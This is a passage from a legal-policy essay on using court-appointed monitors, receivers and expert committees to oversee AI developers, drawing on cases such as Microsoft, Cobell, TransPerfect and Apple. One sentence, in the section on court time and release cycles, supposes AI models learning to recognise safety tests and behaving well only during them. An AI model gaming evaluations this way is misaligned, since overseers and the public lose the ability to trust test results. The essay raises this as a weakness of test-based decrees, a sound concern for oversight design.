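Rikers counts against this approach. After the long original decree failed, the city agreed to concentrate on four basic matters, but the monitor still found no substantial progress. Fewer and better goals may help an organisation that is trying to improve, but they don't replace the power to make an organisation act. Sabel and Simon themselves called their evidence inconclusive.

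A court would also have trouble finding existing goals to adopt for AI, since developers write their own safety plans. A judge who used a company's own plan as the standard would reward developers for promising less.

### How much of the job a judge can hand over

A judge who doesn't understand the technology can listen to the parties' experts or appoint a neutral one. Delegating part of the judge's job is harder, and the D.C. Circuit has found two such appointments improper.

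In the 1997 Microsoft dispute, Judge Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who studied the internet, as special master. According to a Justice Department filing, Jackson did so because the case involved "complex issues of cybertechnology" and contract interpretation, and because he wanted it resolved quickly. Lessig was to take evidence, supervise the exchange of documents, and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. The department stressed in another filing that Jackson had promised only to consider the proposals, so he would still make the decision.

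According to Stanford's *Motion to Revoke Special Master*, Microsoft accused Lessig of bias and argued that technical complexity might justify appointing a technical expert but not a special master. The appeals court halted Lessig's work on 2 February 1998 (Microsoft, 1998), and in June it told Judge Jackson to revoke or revise the appointment. Lessig's main task was to interpret the consent decree, which was the central question in the case, and the judge had to decide that himself even if it was hard. The court was more willing to let a master help carry out a remedy after the judge had decided who was right.

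The second appointment was in *Cobell*. In April 2001 Lamberth made Joseph Kieffer the court's monitor, with both sides' consent, and told him to review everything the Interior Department was doing to reform the trust accounts. By June 2002 the department wanted him removed, and its lawyers argued in *Interior Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Motion to Revoke the Appointment* (2002) that he was intruding in its internal affairs. That September Lamberth gave him a new appointment over the department's objection and held Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt.

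The appeals judges suspended Kieffer on the day they heard the case, without being asked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judges Suspend Court Monitor*. Chief Judge Ginsburg (2003) wrote the July decision that removed Kieffer and overturned the contempt findings. He described Kieffer's role as "investigative, quasi-inquisitorial, quasi-prosecutorial", and thought a judge could not impose such a role on an unwilling party. Kieffer had gone looking for problems, much as an opposing party would, instead of checking compliance with a specific remedial order, as court monitors normally do.

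These limits leave considerable room for a monitor at an AI company. A judge could appoint someone to check whether the company was following an order that listed its duties. If the company consented, the monitor could look more widely. It would be risky to give a monitor a general instruction to find out whether the company was safe, especially before anyone had proved a violation. Part of the objection in *Cobell* was that a court should not supervise a government department so closely, and that part would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

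Technical committees are a more cautious way to use experts. When Microsoft settled the later antitrust case, the 2002 judgment created a committee of three software experts who had offices at the company and access to its source code. They could investigate complaints and report to the government. But the judgment barred them from testifying in court and barred the use of their findings in any enforcement hearing, so the government would have had to gather its own evidence of a breach.

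Mehta used a similar committee in the Google search case. His 2025 remedy requires Google to share some of its search data with competitors, which raises difficult questions about what data to share and how to protect users' privacy. A committee of experts in fields such as software engineering, AI and data security can examine Google's systems and advise on those questions. Mehta has already set the remedy's purpose and limits, and he keeps the power to settle disputes.

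Florida's request for outside approval of OpenAI's new models resembles Lessig's appointment more than it resembles either committee. It goes further in one respect, because an outside approver could refuse a model, while Lessig could only propose an answer. The state would have a better chance if it asked for an order under which the judge lists the required tests, a committee runs them, and either side can bring a disputed result back to the judge.

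### Why courts defer to agencies

Judges usually don't replace an expert agency's prediction with their own. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactivity into the environment. Nobody knew whether this was true, since no permanent storage site existed. An appeals court rejected the assumption, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it.

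Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Congress had assigned that work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the staff to do it. The judges only had to check that the commission had considered the uncertainties and explained a rational connection between the evidence and its choice.

Agencies still have to give reasons. Eighteen days later, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court ruled against the government's highway safety agency for dropping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. The agency had not explain​ed why it didn't simply require airbags. A judge doesn't need engineering training to notice that an agency has skipped an obvious alternative.

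No American agency is responsible for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release. A judge asked to stop a release would therefore hear the developer predict that the model was safe and the plaintiff's experts predict that it was dangerous, with no agency prediction to review. Deferring to the developer would make little sense, because Congress has not given it the decision and it has a financial interest in the answer. If a statute gave the decision to an expert agency, judges would review the agency's prediction, as they did in 1983, which is far easier than deciding for themselves.

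### Court time and release time

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, an average of about seven to nine weeks apart. The table compares the time courts took with an eight-week release interval.

| Court action | Time taken | Eight-week release cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Locking an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account | 3 days | 0.1 |
| Injunction for Anthropic against the Defense Department | 17 days | 0.3 |
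| PG&E's first wildfire conditions, from proposal to adoption | 83 days | 1.5 |
| Microsoft's browser, from injunction to reversal | 194 days | 3.5 |
| Boston Housing Authority, from lawsuit to receivership order | 4 years 5 months | 29 |
| Google search, from lawsuit to remedy ruling | 4 years 10 months | 32 |
| California prison medical care, from lawsuit to receiver's start | 5 years | 33 |
| Rikers, from consent decree to choice of manager | 10 years 3 months | 67 |

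For example, the government sued Google in October 2020, and Mehta ruled on the remedy 254 weeks later, in September 2025. A developer that released a model every eight weeks would have released about 32 in that time. By the end of November 2026, Florida's motion against OpenAI had been pending for nine weeks, slightly longer than one such release cycle.

The sceptics are clearly right that courts are slow to transfer control of an organisation, but courts can issue simple orders more quickly. In the two fastest cases, the judge only had to keep an account locked or suspend a government action for a while. In Jackson, the judge approved an outside manager on the day the government filed suit, but the city had agreed to everything in advance.

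Much of the delay in the slow cases also had little to do with how fast judges can decide. In Boston, most of the time passed under milder orders that the housing authority failed to carry out. Dozens of release cycles could likewise pass while a developer kept promising to do better.

An order about one product can become obsolete before an appeal ends. In Microsoft's case, the appeals court ruled on an order about Windows 95 two days before Windows 98 went on sale. But judges can adapt if a case stays open. The government sued Google two years before ChatGPT was released. By the time Judge Mehta decided on a remedy, he thought generative AI had changed the course of the case, and he applied some of his restrictions to Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine.

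A court could keep up with AI releases better if it settled most issues before disputes over particular models arose. A decree could cover every future model above a certain level of capability, name the tests, and require the company to notify the monitor when training begins. Settling those terms might take a year. After that, a dispute about a particular model could take two or three weeks, because the only question would be whether it had passed. Training takes months, so early notice would give everyone more time than the gap between releases suggests.

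The weakness of this plan is that the tests would also become outdated. If new models learned to recognise the tests and behave well during them, a company could comply fully with a decree that no longer protected anyone. The parties would have to revise the tests regularly, and if a company contested a revision, the judge would have to decide.

### Sorting the questions

The table sorts some questions about an AI model by how well a court could answer them.

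| Question | What the judge would rely on | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the test it had promised? | Test records and sworn testimony | Good |
| Did it give an assessor the agreed access? | The agreement and access logs | Good |
| Did it fix a known gap in its network? | An outside expert's attempt to get through | Good, with technical help |
| Was the test thorough enough? | Competing experts and other developers' practice | Fair |
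| Would withdrawing the model prevent more harm than it caused? | Predictions about attackers, customers and rivals | Poor |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A view about which dangers are worth accepting | Very poor, unless a law sets the limit |

A judge would need some care even in deciding whether a developer had run a promised test. PG&E had inspection records for equipment that later failed. A developer could likewise run a hacking test so half-heartedly that a dangerous model appeared harmless. An order would need to specify which version of the model to test, with which tools and for how long. A judge could then establish that the company had complied, but the model might still be dangerous in a way the test didn't cover.

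Courts have long experience judging whether precautions were thorough enough, since they regularly decide whether doctors and engineers met the standards of their profession. They can also find that an entire industry's standards are too low. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the judges thought the whole industry had been too slow to adopt them. A judge could similarly decide that all AI developers were testing too little, though experts would probably disagree more about how much testing a new model needs than tug captains did about whether a radio was useful.

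Acceptable risk is different because more evidence might not settle it. Even if every expert agreed that a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster and would probably speed up medical research, they could still disagree about whether to release it, and a judge's opinion would deserve no special weight. At Millstone, the commissioners who decided how much risk to accept had a published licence and a mandate from Congress. If Congress or a state legislature set a limit for AI, a court could ask whether a model exceeded it.

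A judge can't always put off the question. If a plaintiff asks for an emergency order and the judge refuses, the release goes ahead on the managers' view of the risk. A short pause with a fixed end date is easier to justify than a ban, since the company loses only a few weeks of sales if the judge is wrong. But if the judge wrongly lets a company publish a model for anyone to download, no later order can get the copies back.

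## What receivers and monitors are rewarded for

A judge who can't tell whether an AI model is safe can appoint someone who knows more. That person will also want an income, protection from lawsuits and a good reputation with whoever might hire them next. These interests can make the appointee too cautious or too lenient, depending on who pays and who assigns blame. Two well-documented appointments, at a translation company and at Apple, show how this works.

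### TransPerfect's custodian

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe started TransPerfect in 1992 while they were students. The company was profitable, but they had broken off an engagement and by 2014 could no longer run it together. Elting owned half the shares, while Shawe owned 49 percent and controlled his mother's 1 percent. Each founder had one of the two board seats, so neither could outvote the other. In May 2014 Elting asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, to appoint a custodian and have the company sold.

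Chancellor Andre Bouchard held a six-day trial and tried mediation, then appointed Robert Pincus, a partner at the law firm Skadden, as custodian on 13 August 2015. Pincus became a third director, with a vote on any important question that divided the founders, and he had to organise a sale. Delaware custodians normally keep a company going, and selling a solvent one over an owner's objection was unusual. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2017 in a majority opinion by Justice Seitz.

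In the last round of Pincus's auction, H.I.G., an investment firm that owned TransPerfect's main competitor, slightly outbid Shawe. Pincus recommended Shawe anyway, because his offer had fewer conditions and he would keep nearly all the employees. Shawe paid $385 million for Elting's half, which valued the company at $770 million. Pincus earned the same hourly rate whoever won, which made it easier for him to consider the employees than if he had earned a commission on the sale price.

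### What hourly pay did to the dispute

*In re TransPerfect Global* (Bouchard, 2021) sets out the terms of Pincus's job. He charged his usual rate as a Skadden partner and could hire Skadden to help him at its usual rates. He asked the judge to approve his bills each month, and TransPerfect paid them. He and his firm had judicial immunity, the protection from lawsuits that judges enjoy, and the company had to pay for their defence if anyone sued them anyway. Under the 2016 sale order, he was also presumed to have made his decisions in good faith.

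Pincus needed the protection, because Shawe and his mother sued Elting's lawyers, her financial adviser and her husband, and a TransPerfect employee sued both Pincus and Bouchard. Judges dismissed all the suits. Few lawyers would have taken the job if they had to pay to defend themselves against an owner like Shawe.

But the same terms gave Pincus little financial reason to avoid a fight. The sale closed in May 2018, and he stayed on to finish a few tasks. In mid-2019 he billed TransPerfect about $65,000 for work on two lawsuits connected with the auction. TransPerfect, which now belonged almost entirely to Shawe, sued Pincus in Nevada rather than objecting in Delaware, although Bouchard had reserved such disputes for his own court. In October Bouchard held the company and Shawe in contempt and set a fine of $30,000 for each day the Nevada suit continued. TransPerfect dropped the suit the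 day before the fines were due to start.

The dispute over the fees then cost far more than the original $65,000. Traynor (2022), in *Transperfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus*, lists $365,127 for Pincus's efforts to enforce the orders on that sum and $594,793 for answering a 202-page objection to his bills. Pincus requested $3.87 million for the 20 months to December 2020. In a 135-page opinion, Bouchard allowed $3.24 million, excluding charges such as Skadden's time preparing its bills. He discharged Pincus in April 2021, nearly three years after the sale closed. In June 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the fees and the contempt finding against the company, but it cleared Shawe of contempt because Bouchard had not found that Shawe personally directed the Nevada suit.

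Bouchard blamed Shawe for most of the expense, and the record supports him. Bouchard had already ordered Shawe to pay Elting $7.1 million for trying to destroy evidence and lying about it under oath. TransPerfect called the custodianship a "gravy train" and put the total custodial fees at over $50 million, which would be about 6 percent of the sale value, though that figure comes from one side of a bitter dispute. Even if Shawe started most of the fights, Skadden earned its normal rates on all of them. An ordinary client can tell a lawyer to stop when a legal argument gets too expensive, but TransPerfect could not do that to Pincus.

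Only Bouchard could, and he had also chosen Pincus. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order of Discharge*, Pincus volunteered at the court's request. Bouchard did cut the bills, so he didn't approve them automatically. But a judge who finds that an appointee has been wasteful must also admit to having chosen badly, which few judges would want to do.

### Apple's antitrust monitor

In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had helped five publishers fix the price of e-books. She ordered the company to improve its antitrust policies and training, and that October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer and former Justice Department inspector general, to review them. Apple had not agreed to a monitor. The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple nominated Bromwich and had to approve his fees, which Apple paid.

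Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15 percent administrative fee. He lacked antitrust expertise, so he brought in a specialist at $1,025 an hour. Cote had ordered him to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, but within six days he was asking to interview directors. His bill for the first two weeks was $138,432, or about 109 hours at his own rate. He also wrote to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and to the board, urging them to deal with him directly rather than through their outside lawyers.

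Apple thought Bromwich had started early so that he could earn more. Bromwich said that Judge Cote had privately told him to get off to a fast start. He also seems to have expected the cooperation he was used to, because every company he had monitored before had consented to being monitored.

In January 2014, Cote refused to remove Bromwich. The Second Circuit upheld her decision in *United States v. Apple Inc.* (2015) but criticised much of the arrangement. The judges found it "remarkable" that Bromwich had filed a sworn statement as part of the government's case against Apple's request for a stay. They also disliked that he had to settle his fee with Apple's opponents, and wrote of the "ineluctable rapport between a lawyer and a generous client". Apple had to put up with him or threaten the income of someone who worked for a powerful court. By the time of the ruling, he had accepted $1,000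 an hour. The judges held that his fees alone could not disqualify him, because any replacement would also have charged fees.

Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but blamed Apple for much of the trouble. Cote had set up a quick procedure for complaints, but Apple had hardly used it. The company waited until the 90 days were almost over to tell her that Bromwich had started too soon.

The limit that the Second Circuit placed on Bromwich's job in February 2014 mattered more than his rate. He could judge whether Apple's compliance programme was suitable and how Apple explained it to employees, but he could not investigate whether employees were obeying the law. This prevented him from steadily expanding his own job, but it also kept him from investigating the most important question. Under a similar limit, a monitor at an AI developer could read the safety plan and watch staff training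 sessions but could not find out whether anyone had skipped a test.

In April 2015, the technology blogger Gruber (2015) quoted a Wall Street Journal editorial complaining that Bromwich had hinted he might need more than his two-year term. The newspaper was hostile to Bromwich throughout. The Justice Department later recommended against an extension, and the monitorship ended on time that October. Pincus, whose appointment had no end date, stayed for more than five and a half years.

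### Treating the company as a client

Bromwich got on badly with the company he monitored, and some scholars think monitors should aim for a closer relationship. In *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (2014), law professor Veronica Root argues that corporate monitors already do much of what a company's lawyer does. They investigate why the company broke the law and advise it on how to avoid doing so again. Root proposed a statute to keep communications among the monitor, the company and the government confidential. She expected companies to speak more frankly if their words were less likely to end up in a newspaper or a private lawsuit.

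The obvious danger is capture, where a monitor comes to share the company's view of its own conduct. Root relies on the government to prevent this, since officials would see everything that passed between the monitor and the company. She is less worried about secrecy, because the public would still learn about any misconduct, if not the details. She mentions the insurer AIG, which told a court it had agreed to disclose fully to an outside consultant on the understanding that the consultant's reports would stay confidential.

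Her safeguard would work only if officials read and understood the material. It would not help where a developer hires its own assessors without involving a government agency, as OpenAI did in November 2026. Root also distinguishes monitors from gatekeepers, such as auditors, who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding their consent. Someone with a veto over AI releases would be a gatekeeper. Friendly relations with a company may help an outsider find out what went wrong, but they also make it harder to refuse a release its managers are counting on.

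Root (2017), in *Constraining Monitors*, concludes that reputation is the main constraint on monitors. Courts and legislators had tried to regulate them with little success, and bar associations were reluctant to oversee work that was only partly legal practice. Monitors who were not lawyers faced no formal constraint. Most people able to evaluate an AI model are engineers, so they would probably face none either.

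Concern for their reputation will make monitors more careful only if the people whose opinion matters to them want careful monitors. Bromwich depended on prosecutors and judges for his next appointment, but a monitor nominated by companies needs their good opinion. The monitored company can also attack an appointee's reputation. An organisation incorporated by a TransPerfect employee ran advertisements criticising the cost of the sale, including Skadden's fees. A large AI developer could afford a much bigger campaign against an assessor who refused to approve its model.

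### Whether monitors reduce violations

Counting violations can't show whether monitors work, because prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the companies they trust least. Those companies might break the law more often than others even if the monitors were helping. Monitors also raise the count by finding violations that would otherwise stay hidden. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its settlements with companies, many of which included monitors, were effective.

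In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, Root Martinez (2026) was still asking for meaningful measures of behavioural change, twelve years after she proposed treating the company as a client. She warned that without them, monitorships could become "costly symbols of accountability". Individual cases don't settle whether monitoring changes behaviour either. Violence at Rikers was higher after nine years of monitoring. Outside checks at Millstone accompanied extensive repairs, but the owner could not restart its reactors until the checks were finished.

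The Justice Department has put more weight on the cost of monitors since May 2025, when Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, issued new rules for monitors in settlements with companies. Under these rules, prosecutors should ask for a monitor only if the expected benefits outweigh the costs. The rules also call for caps on hourly rates, an approved budget, and meetings between the monitor, the company and the department at least twice a year. The company proposes candidates, and the department chooses the monitor.

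These rules would have prevented some of what happened at TransPerfect and Apple, but they apply only to the Criminal Division's agreements, not to people appointed by judges. They also give companies a large role in choosing monitors, so a lawyer who hopes to be a candidate again has a reason to be known as inexpensive and easy to work with.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to release two models. In this invented example, each release brings the public 100 units of benefit, and an accident would cause 10,000 units of harm. The safer model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an accident, so its expected harm is 50 and releasing it leaves the public 50 better off on average. The riskier model has a 3 percent chance, so its expected harm is 300 and releasing it leaves the public 200 worse off on average. The public gains on average from a release whenever the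 risk is below 1 percent.

Now suppose that whoever approves the model loses reputation worth 200 if there is an accident. A court appointee gets no credit for a successful release. A monitor chosen and paid by the company expects approval to bring further work worth 10. Either one neither gains nor loses anything by refusing.

| Who gains or loses from approval | Safer model (0.5% risk) | Riskier model (3% risk) |
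|---|---|---|
| The public | 100 − 50 = **+50** | 100 − 300 = **−200** |
| Court appointee, blamed only for accidents | 0 − 1 = **−1** | 0 − 6 = **−6** |
| Company-paid monitor who wants more work | 10 − 1 = **+9** | 10 − 6 = **+4** |

The court appointee refuses both models, so the public loses the 50 it would have gained from the safer one. The company's monitor approves both and would approve any model with a risk below 5 percent. Neither needs to be dishonest, because nobody knows the true risk of a new model, and a monitor who wants to approve it can believe the lower estimate.

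An appointee who gained 2 from each successful approval and bore one hundredth of the loss from any accident would make the right choice both times. Approving the safer model would be worth +1 to that person, and approving the riskier one −4. Cunningham's *Beyond Liability* similarly considers rewarding gatekeepers for good work instead of relying only on liability and reputation. For an AI release, the reward is hard to set. If an accident would really cause a loss of 100,000, the same appointee would approve models ten times too risky.

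In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, complained that he could not find a single congressional inquiry into the agency's failure to approve a new drug, although Congress had often investigated approvals. Patients who miss out on a useful drug seldom know it, and people who would have benefited from a delayed AI model would be just as hard to identify.

The best evidence on company-paid checkers comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat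 some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories in this group reduced their pollution.

The table leaves out the option of asking for more tests. An appointee who charges by the hour earns more by postponing the decision, whoever pays the bill. At an AI developer, a sensible request for another month of testing would look the same as a request made to prolong the job.

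### Remedies and their costs

A fixed term is the simplest way to keep an appointment from continuing indefinitely. It worked at Apple, partly because Bromwich could not extend it himself. But a company can wait for the term to run out, and PG&E's probation expired while the judge still thought the company dangerous. At one release every eight weeks, a two-year term would cover about thirteen releases, enough for an assessor to learn how a developer works. The judge should extend the term only after finding that the company has fallen short, and should not rely on the appointee as the only witness.

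Fee caps reduce the reward for prolonging an argument, but a cap on total spending also lets a determined company work out how much resistance would exhaust the budget. If Pincus had been working within a fixed budget, Shawe could have used up nearly $600,000 of it with one long objection. A better rule would cap fees for routine work and let the judge charge the cost of frivolous objections to the company. Deciding which objections were frivolous could take the judge a lot of work, since Bouchard needed 135 pages to deal with Pincus's bills.

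Paying through a court removes the company's control over the money, but somebody still has to set the fee. In Apple's case, the company's opponents had that power. A common fund would be more neutral. Every large AI developer would pay into it, and the fund would choose an assessor for each model and pay a fixed fee, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Developers could no longer reward a lenient assessor, though they would surely lobby whoever ran the fund. Rechecking the work would also be harder than in Gujarat, because a second team can't measure the chance of a disaster the way it can measure smoke from a chimney, though it can test whether an AI agent is still able to reach the internet.

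An assessor who must leave on a set date has less reason to please the company. But the replacement team would lack the old team's knowledge and would have to learn the developer's systems while new models kept arriving. American law deals with the same problem in company audits by requiring the lead partner to change every five years while letting the audit firm stay. A similar rule for AI developers would preserve more knowledge, but the firm would still want to keep the customer.

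Publishing the appointee's reasons could correct some of their excessive caution. If they had to state the estimated risk and what the public would lose by waiting, other experts could criticise a refusal as too strict. Without publication, people notice only the approvals that end badly. But a full explanation might teach attackers how to misuse the model, and employees may say less if they expect to read their words later. Root considers publishing reports with the sensitive parts removed, as the Federal Trade Commission does with some of its privacy assessments, but doubts that this would satisfy people who want full disclosure. Smith, reviewing her later work, notes that she opposes a single transparency rule for all monitorships because they differ so much. A refusal to release a model probably needs more publicity than advice on staff training.

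A company can appeal to try to overturn an unreasonable refusal. Appeals are less useful against unreasonable approvals, because a developer won't appeal against permission to release its own model and the people at risk may not know about it. A public body would therefore need the right to appeal too, and the release would have to wait while it appealed. Appeals are also slow and expensive. Bromwich had served 19 months of his two-year term when the Second Circuit ruled, and disputes over TransPerfect's custodianship reached Delaware's highest court five times. An AI developer would need something more like Cote's complaints procedure, with a decision in days.

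Personal liability is the hardest remedy to design. Court appointees usually share the judge's immunity for acts within their authority. Since *Barton v. Barbour* (1881), anyone suing a receiver in another court has generally needed the appointing court's permission, although Congress has made an exception for suits over how a receiver runs a business. Root suggests research into holding monitors personally responsible for misconduct. But no individual could pay for a disaster, and liability for any serious accident would make the appointee in the example even more reluctant to approve the safer model.

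Liability would do more good if it covered gross failures in how the appointee reached a decision, such as concealing shares in the company or approving a model without reading the test results. Disappointed developers would still sue, so the appointee would need insurance, and someone would have to pay for it.

Most of these measures weaken the company's influence over a lenient monitor. Only published reasons, appeals and a reward for good releases do much about a court appointee who refuses everything. The remedy should therefore depend on who appoints the outsider. A common fund would probably help most with assessors whom a developer hires, while requiring published reasons and allowing a quick appeal would be more useful for a receiver or a court's monitor.

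### Finding experts without ties to developers

All of this depends on a judge finding someone suitable. The Second Circuit explained that under Rule 53, a court-appointed monitor must meet the same standards of impartiality as a judge. A judge can't decide a case about a company in which he owns even one share, so a former OpenAI researcher who still held OpenAI stock would normally have to sell it or stand aside. Shares in a rival could also be a problem, since a delay at OpenAI might make them more valuable.

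Most people who have recently helped build the largest models did so at a handful of companies that pay partly in shares. Many independent experts have worked for a developer or may do so later. Paul Christiano, for instance, led research at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which the assessor METR grew, worked on AI safety for the American government, and then joined OpenAI's board. None of this is improper, and it has given him unusually broad knowledge. But a strict rule against past or future ties would exclude him and many others a judge would want.

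Cote's solution at Apple was to appoint an experienced generalist and let him hire experts. Root Martinez recommends teams that combine legal knowledge with expertise in the industry and in how organisations behave. A judge could put a lawyer with no ties to AI in charge of several engineers and make each of them disclose their shares and past employers. The lawyer would be independent but might not notice when the engineers were too lenient with a former colleague. The company would also have to pay for two sets of experts, as Apple did.

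A court could instead require an engineer to sell any AI shares and stay out of the industry for a year or two afterwards. Sargent & Lundy accepted a ban of this kind at Millstone, but it covered only one of the firm's many customers. An AI engineer barred from working for any developer would give up most of the available jobs. Few would agree unless someone paid them for the waiting period, and that could cost more than the monitoring.

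A government laboratory or a common fund could employ such people permanently, so that they would not depend on developers for their next contract. It would have to pay them well enough to stay, even when no court needed a monitor. It would also have to hire them before a case arose, because a judge who began looking after an accident would have only a few weeks to find a team, and the developer's lawyers would object to every candidate who had worked for a competitor.
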